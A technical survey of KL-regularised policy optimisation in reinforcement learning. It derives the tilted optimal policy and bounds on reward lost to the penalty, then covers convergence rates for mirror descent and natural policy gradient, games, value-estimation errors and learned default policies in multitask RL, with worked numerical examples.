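# KL-regularised policy optimisation: convergence, and what happens when the reference policy is far from the learner

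## What does a KL penalty toward a reference policy ask the learner to do?

KL-regularised policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement-learning methods in which a system learns to earn reward while a penalty keeps its behaviour close to that of a second system, the reference. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Versions of the method appear in imitation learning and recommender systems. Developers of language models use it in fine-tuning, usually with the model from before fine-tuning as the reference.

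The KL penalty changes which policy training ends with, how quickly training gets there and how much feedback it uses. The size of these effects depends on how far the reference policy is from the best behaviour and from the learner. Some algebra gives the final policy exactly.

### Policies, rewards and two KL divergences

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and π(y | x) is the probability that policy π responds to x with y. The reward r(x, y) scores that response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats language-model training as a contextual bandit, in which the learner gives one response to each prompt and receives a reward, and the response doesn't affect later prompts. When there is only one prompt, the notation omits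 x.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. The reference policy, π₀, gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so its average reward is 0.82. It is a decent policy, but 80% of the time it chooses the second response, which is slightly worse than the best.

For any response, the log-ratio is the (natural) logarithm of the learner's probability divided by the reference's. It is positive where the learner has become more likely than the reference to give that response, and negative where it has become less likely. The reverse KL divergence averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from the learner:

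KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), swaps the two policies and averages over responses drawn from the reference. Both divergences are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, but their values can be very different. Suppose the learner stops giving the bad response and scales up the other two in proportion, so the probabilities become 1/9, 8/9 and 0. The reverse KL is log(10/9), about 0.105. The forward KL is infinite because the learner never gives a response that the reference gives one time in ten.

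If the learner gives zero probability to a response that the reference can produce, that response adds nothing to the reverse KL, however common it is under the reference, but makes the forward KL infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, derives the usual labels from this, calling forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Papers differ on the term "zero-forcing". *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) follows common usage and applies it to reverse KL, while *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to forward KL.

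Neither divergence depends on the rewards. A learner that dropped the best response instead of the bad one, ending with probabilities 0, 8/9 and 1/9, would have the same reverse KL of 0.105.

### The objective and the policy that maximises it

The standard penalty is the reverse KL. The regularised objective is

J(π) = (average reward of π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of departing from the reference. Many papers write η for 1/β, so that a large η means a weak penalty; Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, do so for the one-prompt case.

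Since the reverse KL is an average over the learner's own responses, the penalty applies to each response the learner gives. Response y contributes r(y) minus β times its log-ratio. If the learner gives a response twice as often as the reference does, the penalty is 0.69β each time that response comes up. If the reference never gives the response, the penalty is infinite, and, as Ji and colleagues point out, J drops to minus infinity for any policy that gives it even occasionally. No finite reward can offset this, so every positive β rules out responses that have zero probability under the reference.

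The surcharge also explains the shape of the solution. As a good response becomes more likely, its surcharge grows and its net reward shrinks; as a poor one becomes rarer, its net reward climbs. At the maximum all the net rewards are equal. If they were not, moving a little probability from a response with a low net reward to one with a high net reward would still raise J. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same condition by calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding to one. Setting r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

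πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. This is the tilted policy: the reference, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. Adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged, because the constant cancels in Z. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means nothing until one knows the scale of the rewards.

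A different derivation yields more. Turn the formula around, so that r(y) = β log [πᵦ(y) Z / π₀(y)], and substitute it into J. The reference cancels, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ πᵦ)

The term β log Z does not involve π, and a KL divergence is never negative. So the tilted policy is the only maximiser, and every other policy falls short of it by a known amount:

J(πᵦ) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ πᵦ)

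Zhang (2026) states both facts in one lemma in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* and calls the solution classical. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof in a few lines and credits the result to Levine (2018).

This shortfall identity means that a learner does well on the regularised objective exactly to the extent that it matches the distribution πᵦ. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence without training the base model, looking instead for ways to sample from its tilted version at inference time.

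The same identity holds for problems with many steps, but the exponent in the tilted policy then contains an action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward, and the shortfall becomes a sum. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) credits earlier work for the result that the shortfall equals β times the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences from the learner to the optimal policy at the states the learner visits. A disagreement in a state the learner never reaches therefore adds nothing to the shortfall.

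Here is how four policies score in the three-response example at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Average reward | Reverse KL from reference | J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 | 0.087 |
| Always the best response | 1.000 | 2.303 | 0.770 | 0.137 |
| Always the runner-up | 0.900 | 0.223 | 0.878 | 0.029 |
| Tilted policy | 0.925 | 0.184 | 0.907 | 0 |

The policy with perfect reward scores lowest, and at this β it falls below even the reference that training started from. Always giving a response with reference probability 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23, while the reward gained over the reference is only 0.18. Always giving the runner-up scores quite near the maximum, even though that policy never gives the best response. The shortfall from the maximum is also a reverse KL, averaged over the learner's responses, so losing a response that the tilted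 policy gives a quarter of the time lowers the score by only 0.029.

### How the answer moves with β

Under the tilted policy, the odds between any two responses equal their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). In the example, the runner-up is eight times as likely as the best response under the reference, and the reward gap between them is 0.1. The best response becomes more likely than the runner-up only when exp(0.1/β) exceeds 8, which happens when β is below about 0.048.

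| β | Best | Runner-up | Bad | Average reward | Reward lost | β log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.873 | 0.127 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00001 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.23 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.046 |

At β = 1 the tilted policy is close to the reference. At β = 0.1 the bad response has almost no probability, while the choice between the two good ones still mostly follows the reference. As β decreases, large differences in reward override the reference before small ones do. Training with a moderate penalty therefore removes gross errors well before it settles which of two good answers is better.

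A uniform reference gives every response the same probability, so the penalty no longer favours some responses over others. With K responses, the reverse KL from a uniform policy equals log K minus the learner's entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), so the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that KL regularisation with a uniform reference reduces to entropy regularisation up to an additive constant, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In the example, a uniform reference at β = 0.1 would give the best response probability 0.73, against 0.25 with the original reference.

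The direction of the KL also matters, though less when the penalty is strong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the maximiser under a forward-KL penalty gives each response probability β π₀(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add to one. At β = 0.1, the best response has probability 0.36 and the bad one almost 0.01, compared with about 1 in 87,000 for the bad one under reverse KL. The forward penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference gives, good or bad. At β = 1 the two solutions nearly coincide, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.83 and 0.05 under forward KL and 0.12, 0.84 and 0.04 under reverse KL. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, explains why. When the penalty is large, the maximiser lies within a distance of order 1/β of the reference, and switching the direction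 of the KL makes a difference only at order 1/β².

### How much reward the penalty costs

Let p be the probability that the reference gives an optimal response, 0.1 in the example. Consider the policy that keeps only the optimal responses, in the proportions in which the reference gives them. It earns the highest possible reward, r_max, and its KL divergence from the reference is exactly log(1/p), so it scores r_max − β log(1/p) on the regularised objective. The tilted policy scores at least as much, because it is the maximiser, and its average reward is at least its score, because the penalty is never negative. Therefore

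r_max − (average reward of πᵦ) ≤ β log(1/p)

Huang and colleagues prove this as the one-step case of a more general theorem. For a single prompt, their argument also shows that the lost reward is exactly β [log(pᵦ/p) − KL(πᵦ ‖ π₀)], where pᵦ is the probability of an optimal response under the tilted policy. In the example, the lost reward at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (0.931 − 0.184) ≈ 0.075, as in the table.

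The simple bound can be loose. At β = 1 it allows a loss of 2.30 even though rewards range only from 0 to 1, and at β = 0.02 it is about nine times the true loss. But it correctly shows that the loss is proportional to β and grows only with the logarithm of how rare the optimal responses are. If the reference policy produces an optimal response once in a million attempts, log(1/p) is 13.8, which is six times its value in the example, though the response is a hundred thousand times rarer.

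With right-or-wrong rewards, log(1/p) also determines the β at which the tilted policy switches from mostly wrong to mostly correct answers. Suppose correct answers earn 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference answers correctly with probability p, equal to one in a million. The tilted policy answers correctly about 21% of the time at β = 0.08 and about 95% of the time at β = 0.06. It reaches 50% at about β = 1/log(1/p), or 0.072. A small change in the penalty coefficient can therefore determine whether the policy that maximises the objective usually solves a hard prompt or usually fails on it, as the reference does.

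In problems with many steps, the loss accumulates. For a uniform reference over a set of actions A, Liu bounds the gap between the regularised and unregularised optimum by βH log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that still count.

The same reasoning covers a learner that stops before it reaches the tilted policy. If it falls short of the optimal regularised objective by δ, it can miss up to δ + β log(1/p) of reward, where δ comes from unfinished optimisation and β log(1/p) from the penalty. Results about KL-regularised learning often bound only δ. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with an excellent guarantee on the regularised objective may still do poorly by ordinary reward when the penalty is strong, because the tilted policy is then close to the reference.

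### Three jobs a reference can do

Reference policies serve quite different purposes in practice, and a theorem about one kind may not apply to another, even though the algebra is the same for any π₀.

If the reference policy is fixed throughout training, the objective and its tilted policy are fixed too, so everything above about the endpoint applies directly.

The reference can instead be the previous iterate, the learner's policy from one round ago. Each round then maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from that policy, an update called mirror descent. The penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance the learner can move from its starting policy over many rounds. In a variant of this idea, Zhang penalises movement away from the sampler, the slightly out-of-date copy of the learner that generated the training data. The reference in *EMA Policy Gradient* is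 a moving average of the learner's past parameters, so it follows the learner with a lag.

The starting point is the policy that the first update changes. It does not appear in the objective J, so it would make no difference if an optimiser always found the exact maximiser of a fixed objective. It matters because real algorithms take only finitely many steps. The methods that Huang and colleagues study also learn from responses that the current policy generates, so even without the KL penalty, a learner that starts far from good responses seldom sees one.

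In language-model fine-tuning, the same base model is commonly both the fixed reference policy and the learner's starting point. Evidence that a good base model helps can therefore reflect either a smaller loss of reward from the penalty or more useful samples early in training.

### Three distances, and how to measure them

The problem determines the distance from the reference to the optimum before a fixed-anchor run begins. If we take the optimum to be the policy that keeps only the reference's optimal responses, the KL distance is log(1/p), or 2.30 in the example, and the lost reward is at most β times this distance.

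The penalty depends on how far the learner is from the reference policy. This distance is zero at first if the learner starts from the reference, and developers can estimate it throughout training because they can compute the probability that each policy assigns to any response the learner produces.

The learner's distance from the optimum determines its success. When the target is the regularised objective, the optimum is the tilted policy, and the shortfall identity gives the distance as KL(π ‖ πᵦ). When the target is plain reward, the relevant measure is the probability the learner gives to optimal responses, which cannot be computed without knowing which responses are optimal.

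KL divergence is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so these distances do not combine like ordinary lengths. They also do not indicate the direction in which the learner has moved from the reference. For example, the learner that dropped the bad response and the learner that dropped the best one are both 0.105 from the reference in reverse KL, although the first now gives the best response slightly more often than before and the second can no longer give it.

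Four measures recur in the literature, and they weigh rare responses very differently.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, two policies whose total variation is 0.15 cannot differ in average reward by more than 0.15. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, in either direction. Total variation changes little when a rare response disappears. If a response's probability falls from 0.001 to zero, the total variation between the old and new policies can be as little as 0.001, even if that response was the only correct one.

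KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so whether it reflects such a loss depends on which policy the average is taken over. It also adds up along a sequence, because the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds text.

The largest probability ratio is the maximum of πᵦ(y)/π₀(y) over all responses y. Rohatgi and colleagues call it the "coverage coefficient" and use it because it governs the running time of the simplest exact way to sample from the tilted policy, which is to draw responses from the reference and accept or reject each one. In the example, the largest ratio is 2.5 at β = 0.1. It can grow exponentially with response length because the ratios at each token multiply, whereas log-ratios add. If the ratio is at most 2 at every token, the ratio for a response of H tokens can be as large as 2^H.

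Huang and colleagues define a policy's coverage as the average over prompts of 1/π(optimal responses | x), which is the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce an optimal response. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. The reference in the example has a coverage of 10, and its tilted version at β = 0.1 has 3.9.

When there are several prompts, the hard ones dominate the average coverage. A policy that succeeds half the time on one prompt and once in a thousand on another has a coverage of (2 + 1000)/2 = 501, and the logarithm of that is 6.2. The KL distance from reference to optimum is the average of log(1/p) over the two prompts, where p is the success rate, and it is only 3.8. The log of coverage is never smaller than this average, so bounds on lost reward in terms of log coverage are valid but can overstate the loss when prompts vary in difficulty.

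A small KL divergence from the reference does not guarantee good coverage. The policy that always gives the runner-up has infinite coverage, because it never gives any other response, yet its reverse KL from the reference is only 0.223. It earns 0.9 where the reference earns 0.82, and it scores higher than the reference on the regularised objective at β = 0.1.

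## How fast does training converge when the reference stays fixed?

The rewards, β and a fixed reference determine the tilted policy before training begins, but an algorithm still has to reach it. It can change the policy's probabilities directly or, as is usual in practice, change the parameters of a network that produces them. The first approach has very fast theoretical convergence rates, but much of the difficulty of real training comes from the second.

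### Concave in the probabilities, not in the parameters

For a single prompt, J is easy to maximise over the probabilities themselves. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, and subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence makes J strongly concave. It therefore has a single peak, and its slope shrinks steadily on the way up.

A network usually computes a score for each option, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score). Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, note that the objective is no longer concave in the scores, even with one prompt and a uniform reference. Two responses are enough to see why. Let π be the learner's probability of the better response, u its log-odds in favour of that response, and u* the log-odds under the tilted policy.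 The slope of J is

dJ/du = β π(1 − π)(u* − u)

When β = 0.1 and u* = 10, the slope is 0.25 at u = 0 but only 0.0006 at u = −8, which is further from the peak. The slope is so small there because the learner gives the better response only about once in 3,000 attempts, which makes π(1 − π) tiny. A concave function would be at least as steep at u = −8 as at u = 0, so the objective is not concave in u.

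Huang and colleagues find the same problem in policies whose scores are linear in a set of features. They add that the global smoothness constant, which limits the safe size of a gradient step, can grow as the reference's smallest probability falls. Their convergence theorem covers gradient ascent that starts at the reference, and its proof depends on showing that the parameters stay in a bounded region.

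In problems with many steps, the objective is not concave, even as a function of the action probabilities. Lan (2021) points out in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* that the value function multiplies together the probabilities chosen at different states. Liu describes the regularised objective as strongly concave in the policy, which is true for one-step problems, but proofs of fast convergence in longer problems need some other structure.

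### Each update closes a fixed share of the gap

Mirror descent works on the probabilities. With a fixed reference, each update has two penalties: β for leaving the reference, and 1/s for leaving the current policy πₖ, where s is the step size. The next policy maximises

(average reward of π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/s) KL(π ‖ πₖ)

As with the tilted policy, the net rewards of all responses must be equal at the maximum:

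r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] − (1/s) log [π(y)/πₖ(y)] = constant

The formula for the tilted policy gives r(y) + β log π₀(y) = β log πᵦ(y) + constant. Substituting this and collecting the terms in log π(y) gives

log πₖ₊₁(y) = (1 − a) log πₖ(y) + a log πᵦ(y) + constant, with a = βs/(1 + βs)

So each update moves the learner's log-probabilities a fraction a of the way to the tilted policy's, apart from a shared constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. This constant cancels in the log-odds between two responses. The gap for a pair of responses is the learner's log-odds minus the tilted policy's. Each update multiplies every gap by exactly 1 − a, which equals 1/(1 + βs).

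Natural policy gradient produces the same update by working on the policy's parameters. It divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy. In the two-response example the Fisher information is π(1 − π), the factor that flattened the slope, so dividing by it leaves β(u* − u). For a one-step problem with a uniform reference, Cen and colleagues prove that the largest error in any log-probability after k updates is at most 2(1 − βη)ᵏ times its starting value, where η is their learning rate. The contraction is the same as before if η = s/(1 + βs), and the factor of 2 allows for the normalising constant. Cen and colleagues also plot the natural and plain gradient methods on a problem with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The natural gradient takes a more direct path to the optimum, and both methods converge faster at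 β = 1 than at β = 0.1.

In the three-response example from the previous section, a learner that starts at the reference with β = 0.1 and s = 10 has a = 1/2, and its policy changes as follows.

| Updates | Best | Runner-up | Bad | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.828 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.769 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
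| Limit (tilted policy) | 0.254 | 0.746 | 0.00001 | 0 |

The first update removes most of the bad response's probability and most of the shortfall. After that, the shortfall drops to about a quarter each time the gaps halve, because a small KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

If the learner starts at the reference, its policy after k updates is exactly the optimal one for a larger penalty coefficient, β/(1 − (1 − a)ᵏ). Stopping early therefore has the same effect as training to convergence with a larger β. In the table, this coefficient is 0.2 after one update, 0.133 after two and 0.114 after three.

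With very small steps, the updates approximate a continuous pull towards the reference. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives such a pull in a model of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where every answer is either good or bad. A KL penalty on the split between good and bad answers moves the log-odds of a good answer towards their reference value, at a rate of β times the difference between the two. The penalty doesn't change the proportions within each class.

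### What a distant start costs

The number of updates needed is log(starting gap/target gap) divided by log(1 + βs). At β = 0.1 and s = 10, a gap of 8 takes 10 updates to fall to 0.01 and a gap of 80 takes 13, even though the first learner's odds start out wrong by a factor of about 3,000 and the second's by a factor of more than 10³⁴.

If the learner starts at the reference, the quality of the reference doesn't affect this count. The starting gap between two responses is then their difference in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the gap cannot exceed 10, whether the reference gives the best response one time in ten or one time in a billion. A gap of 80 can arise at this β only if the learner starts somewhere other than the reference. A poor reference can still lower the reward after convergence, because the tilted policy can fall short of the optimal reward by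 up to β log(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of an optimal response.

Weakening the penalty reduces the lasting loss of reward but slows the contraction. At β = 0.01 and s = 10, the starting gap can be as large as 100 and each update shrinks it by only 9%, so reaching 0.01 can take 97 updates instead of 10. Raising s to 100 makes each update halve the gap again. In this ideal problem, larger steps always converge faster, and an infinite step reaches the tilted policy in one update. Smaller steps become useful when the rewards or values are estimates.

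Without the fixed penalty, a is zero and the updates do not contract towards a fixed policy. After k updates from π₀, the learner has the tilted policy for a penalty coefficient of 1/(sk), so its reward is at most log(1/p)/(sk) below the best possible. The number of updates needed to guarantee a given reward now grows in proportion to log(1/p). But this run approaches the best possible reward, whereas a run with a fixed penalty soon settles on a policy that falls short of it.

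### Problems with many steps

In a Markov decision process, each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. An action's Q-value is its long-run value.

In 2019, Geist and colleagues set out a general theory of such problems with a penalty. As *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) summarises it, the theory subtracts a strongly convex function of the policy at each state and adapts the Bellman operator, which computes a state's value from those of its successors. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) restates the theory for a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. The optimal policy is again a tilted version of the reference, with optimal Q-values in place of rewards.

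The optimal Q-values are unknown, but the algorithm can evaluate its current policy and move towards the policy that is best for the resulting Q-values, which change as the policy improves. Regularised policy iteration, the extreme version, moves all the way to that policy in every round, and its value error shrinks by a factor of γ each time.

Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, cover partial steps. They name KL to a fixed reference as one of the penalties their theory allows. With exact Q-values and exact updates, the bound on the value error shrinks by a factor of

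1 − a(1 − γ)

per update, for any step size and any starting policy at which the method is well defined. Here a is the same fraction as before, and setting γ = 0 recovers the one-step rate. The value of every state also rises or stays the same at every update. Cen and colleagues obtain this factor for natural policy gradient with a uniform reference. With the largest step they allow, they also show that convergence speeds up further close to the optimum, where the number of updates grows only with log log(1/ε) for a target error of ε.

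This convergence is called linear because the error falls by at least a constant factor with each update. It can still be slow when the horizon is long. With a = 1/2, halving the error bound takes about 14 updates at γ = 0.9 and about 138 at γ = 0.99. As in the one-step problem, the number of updates needed grows with the logarithm of the starting error, but each tenfold increase in that error can add 45 updates at γ = 0.9, compared with three or four in the one-step problem.

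Lan proves a faster convergence factor, γ, for steps large enough that 1 + βs ≥ 1/γ. The proof assumes exact Q-values and a uniform starting policy, but doesn't use the contraction of the Bellman operator. Starting from the uniform policy caps the initial KL distance at the logarithm of the number of actions, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover a learner that begins with very little probability on the right action. Without regularisation, the same method with a constant step has a guaranteed error of order 1/k after k updates. Lan recovers a linear rate for plain reward by adding a KL penalty towards the uniform policy and shrinking it during training.

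Most of these fast rates are for convergence to the regularised optimum. To get within ε of the best plain reward, Cen and colleagues set β proportional to ε. At a fixed learning rate, the number of updates then returns to order 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. It stays logarithmic only if the learning rate rises as β falls. For plain gradient ascent with a relative-entropy penalty, a form of log barrier, they report an earlier guarantee of order 1/ε².

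For references that need not be uniform, Zhang bounds the value lost to the penalty by βH log(1/p_min), where H is the number of steps remaining and p_min is the smallest probability the reference gives to any available action. This bound can be very loose, because it allows for the optimal policy taking the reference's least likely action at every step. If the only reward is at most 1 and comes after 1,000 steps, and p_min is one in a million, the bound is informative only when β is below about 0.00007. The true loss is much smaller if the reference gives high probability to most of the optimal policy's actions.

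### Games

In games, the best policy for one player changes as the opponents learn. Sokota and colleagues (2022) applied the update with two penalties to two-player zero-sum games and called it magnetic mirror descent, the "magnet" being the fixed reference. It converges linearly to a regularised equilibrium, where neither player can improve their payoff, including the penalty, by changing policy alone. Their bound on the KL distance to the equilibrium is multiplied by 1/(1 + βs) at each update, provided the step size is small enough relative to β.

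When two players learn at the same time, too large a step size s can prevent convergence. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails; one wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they differ. If both have a uniform reference, the regularised equilibrium is for each to play heads half the time. Near that point, each simultaneous update multiplies the players' distance from it by √(1 + s²)/(1 + βs). At β = 0.1 and s = 10, the settings that halved the gap for a single learner, this factor is about 5, and the players spiral away from the equilibrium because each reacts too strongly to the other's last policy. With the same β, they converge only when s is below about 0.2. At s = 0.1 the factor is 0.995, so halving the distance takes about 140 updates.

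Some games are closer to single-learner problems. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which a single function tracks, to within an error α, what each player gains by changing policy alone. It shows that, with a fixed reference, each player's update is again an exact interpolation, in log-probabilities, between the current policy and the regularised best response. Every finite game, including matching pennies, meets the definition if α is large enough, so the guarantee is informative only when α is small.

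### Errors in the values

Zhan and colleagues show that if the Q-values are estimated to within ε of the truth, rather than known exactly as assumed so far, the method converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor. For a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, estimates accurate to 0.01 give a floor of at most 0.26, where total discounted reward can reach 10. Raising γ to 0.99 with the same accuracy gives a floor of at most 11.8, where total discounted reward can reach 100. Long problems therefore need much more accurate Q-value estimates.

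Those bounds are for the worst case, where errors keep pushing in the same direction. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) show that a KL penalty towards the previous policy makes the learner implicitly average its Q-value estimates. With β = 0, each round adds s times the latest estimate to the log-probabilities, so the policy after k rounds depends on the sum of all k estimates. If the estimates' errors are independent and have equal variance, averaging 100 estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth. The resulting bound grows linearly with the effective horizon instead of quadratically, so at γ = 0.99 the horizon factor is 100 rather than 10,000.

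With a fixed reference, this average discounts older estimates more heavily. The latest estimate has weight a, the one before it a(1 − a), and so on. At a = 1/2, averaging reduces the typical size of independent errors only to 58% of the original. At a = 0.1 it reduces it to 23%, but in a one-step problem each update then closes only a tenth of the gap. This reduction in error is one reason to prefer a finite step even when an infinite one would be fastest in theory.

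With neural networks, the errors are unlikely to be independent, since each new value estimate usually starts from the previous network and reuses much of the same data. *StaQ* (2025) tests whether averaging still helps on versions of two small control problems, Pendulum and MountainCar, with computable exact Q-values. As training goes on, the weighted average of recent errors falls below the latest error. This supports the averaging argument with neural networks, though only in very small environments.

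### What an exact update requires

The contraction also needs full support, meaning that the learner and the reference must give positive probability to every action the optimal policy might take. The exact update quickly closes the large gap left by a very small probability, but a probability of zero has a log of minus infinity, and no number of updates can raise it. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) accordingly assumes a finite set of actions and a well-defined ratio between the two policies in its convergence proof for KL-regularised policy iteration.

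Networks that generalise across states weaken the guarantee further. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) still proves a linear rate when scores are linear in a set of features, but only down to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the quantities the method uses. The theorem also assumes conditions on the features and on how well the training states cover the states that matter.

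Language models have full support in principle, because the softmax gives every token some probability. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, but explain that the exact update is still infeasible because its normalising constant sums over every possible response, and training samples only a few per prompt. They study a shortcut used to train the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. It penalises distance from the previous policy and replaces the logarithm of the constant with a term based on the average reward.

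Xu and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited samples, the shortcut differs from the mirror-descent update because it solves a problem with an extra penalty on large probability ratios. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.05. An exact mirror-descent update would cut the probability of a wrong answer from 90% to about one in 50 million. By their formula, the shortcut cuts it to about 10%. This smaller step is also less sensitive to errors from small samples. On mathematical reasoning tasks, the shortcut outperformed GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

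## How close to the optimum must the reference be before it helps?

A uniform reference requires no knowledge of the task. A reference that favours good actions should help more. Researchers who train one system on several related tasks learned such references from data before anyone had a theory of how good the references need to be. These researchers usually call the reference a default policy.

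### References learned from related tasks

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy per task and a shared policy that serves as their reference. Each task policy maximises its own reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the shared policy, with an optional entropy bonus to keep it exploring. The shared policy learns by imitating the task policies. If it can represent any policy, the best shared policy is a mixture of the task policies' action probabilities in each state, with more weight on the policies that visit that state often. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a similar mixture for history-dependent policies, weighting each task policy by the probability that it produced the trajectory so far.

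Teh and colleagues first tried the method on a grid world of two rooms joined by a corridor, with a different goal in each task. The shared policy learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, and agents trained with it learned faster than agents trained separately. In eight 3D mazes, the method learned faster and scored higher than baselines without the KL penalty. On eight laser-tag tasks, which differed more from one another, it did not significantly beat separate training.

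A shared reference policy that sees everything the learner sees can end up copying it. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) prevent this by hiding part of the input from the reference, such as the location of the goal. The reference for a simulated four-legged robot then learns how to walk but not where to go. This sped up learning considerably when the body was complex and rewards were rare, but made little or no difference with a simple body or frequent rewards.

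Their experiments also compare better and worse references. On a task of moving a box to a target, a reference pretrained on another box task helped more than one pretrained on walking to targets, and it helped even more when it was given the box's position. In a suite of 3D environments with 648 possible actions, a uniform reference did worse than one that ignored the state and learned only the agent's overall action frequencies. That reference moved forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. With a smaller, hand-picked set of actions, the learned references brought no gain.

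### Measuring closeness

*Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) measures the quality of a reference by α, its total variation distance from the optimal policy in each state. There is always an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, so α is the probability that the reference picks a different one. With four actions, a uniform reference has α = 0.75.

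The theory covers finite problems with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The policy is a tabular softmax, which has a separate score for every action in every state, and the learner follows the exact gradient. The penalty is β times the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over all states.

The forward KL avoids the flat slope that plain gradient ascent meets under reverse KL. Take two responses whose rewards differ by 1, and let p be the reference's probability of the better one. If the learner gives the better response with probability π and log-odds u, then

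dJ/du = π(1 − π) + β(p − π)

As π approaches zero, the first term vanishes but the second approaches βp. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the slope at u = −8 is about 0.05, more than 80 times the slope under reverse KL. Because this limit is proportional to p, a stuck learner starts moving sooner when the reference favours the better response.

With a uniform reference, this penalty is a log barrier, so it grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues proved the 1/ε² guarantee for plain gradient ascent in this case, and Moskovitz and colleagues work out how the guarantee changes with the reference.

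### The factor κ

Their proof looks at a policy where training has nearly stopped, meaning that no component of the gradient exceeds β/(2SA). Suppose that in some state this policy would still gain by switching to the optimal action. The reward part of the gradient then raises that action's probability, so the penalty part cannot also be raising it by much. It follows that the learner already gives the optimal action a probability of at least

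1 − α − 1/(2A)

The reward part of the gradient is proportional to this probability multiplied by the gain from switching. Since the total gradient is small and the penalty can offset only a limited amount, the gain must be small too. Combining the gains across states gives

(best reward) − (learner's reward) ≤ βκD/(1 − γ), with κ = 2A(1 − α)/(2A(1 − α) − 1)

If α varies between states, the bound uses the average of κ. D is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts there. It is large when training seldom starts in a state that the optimal policy visits often.

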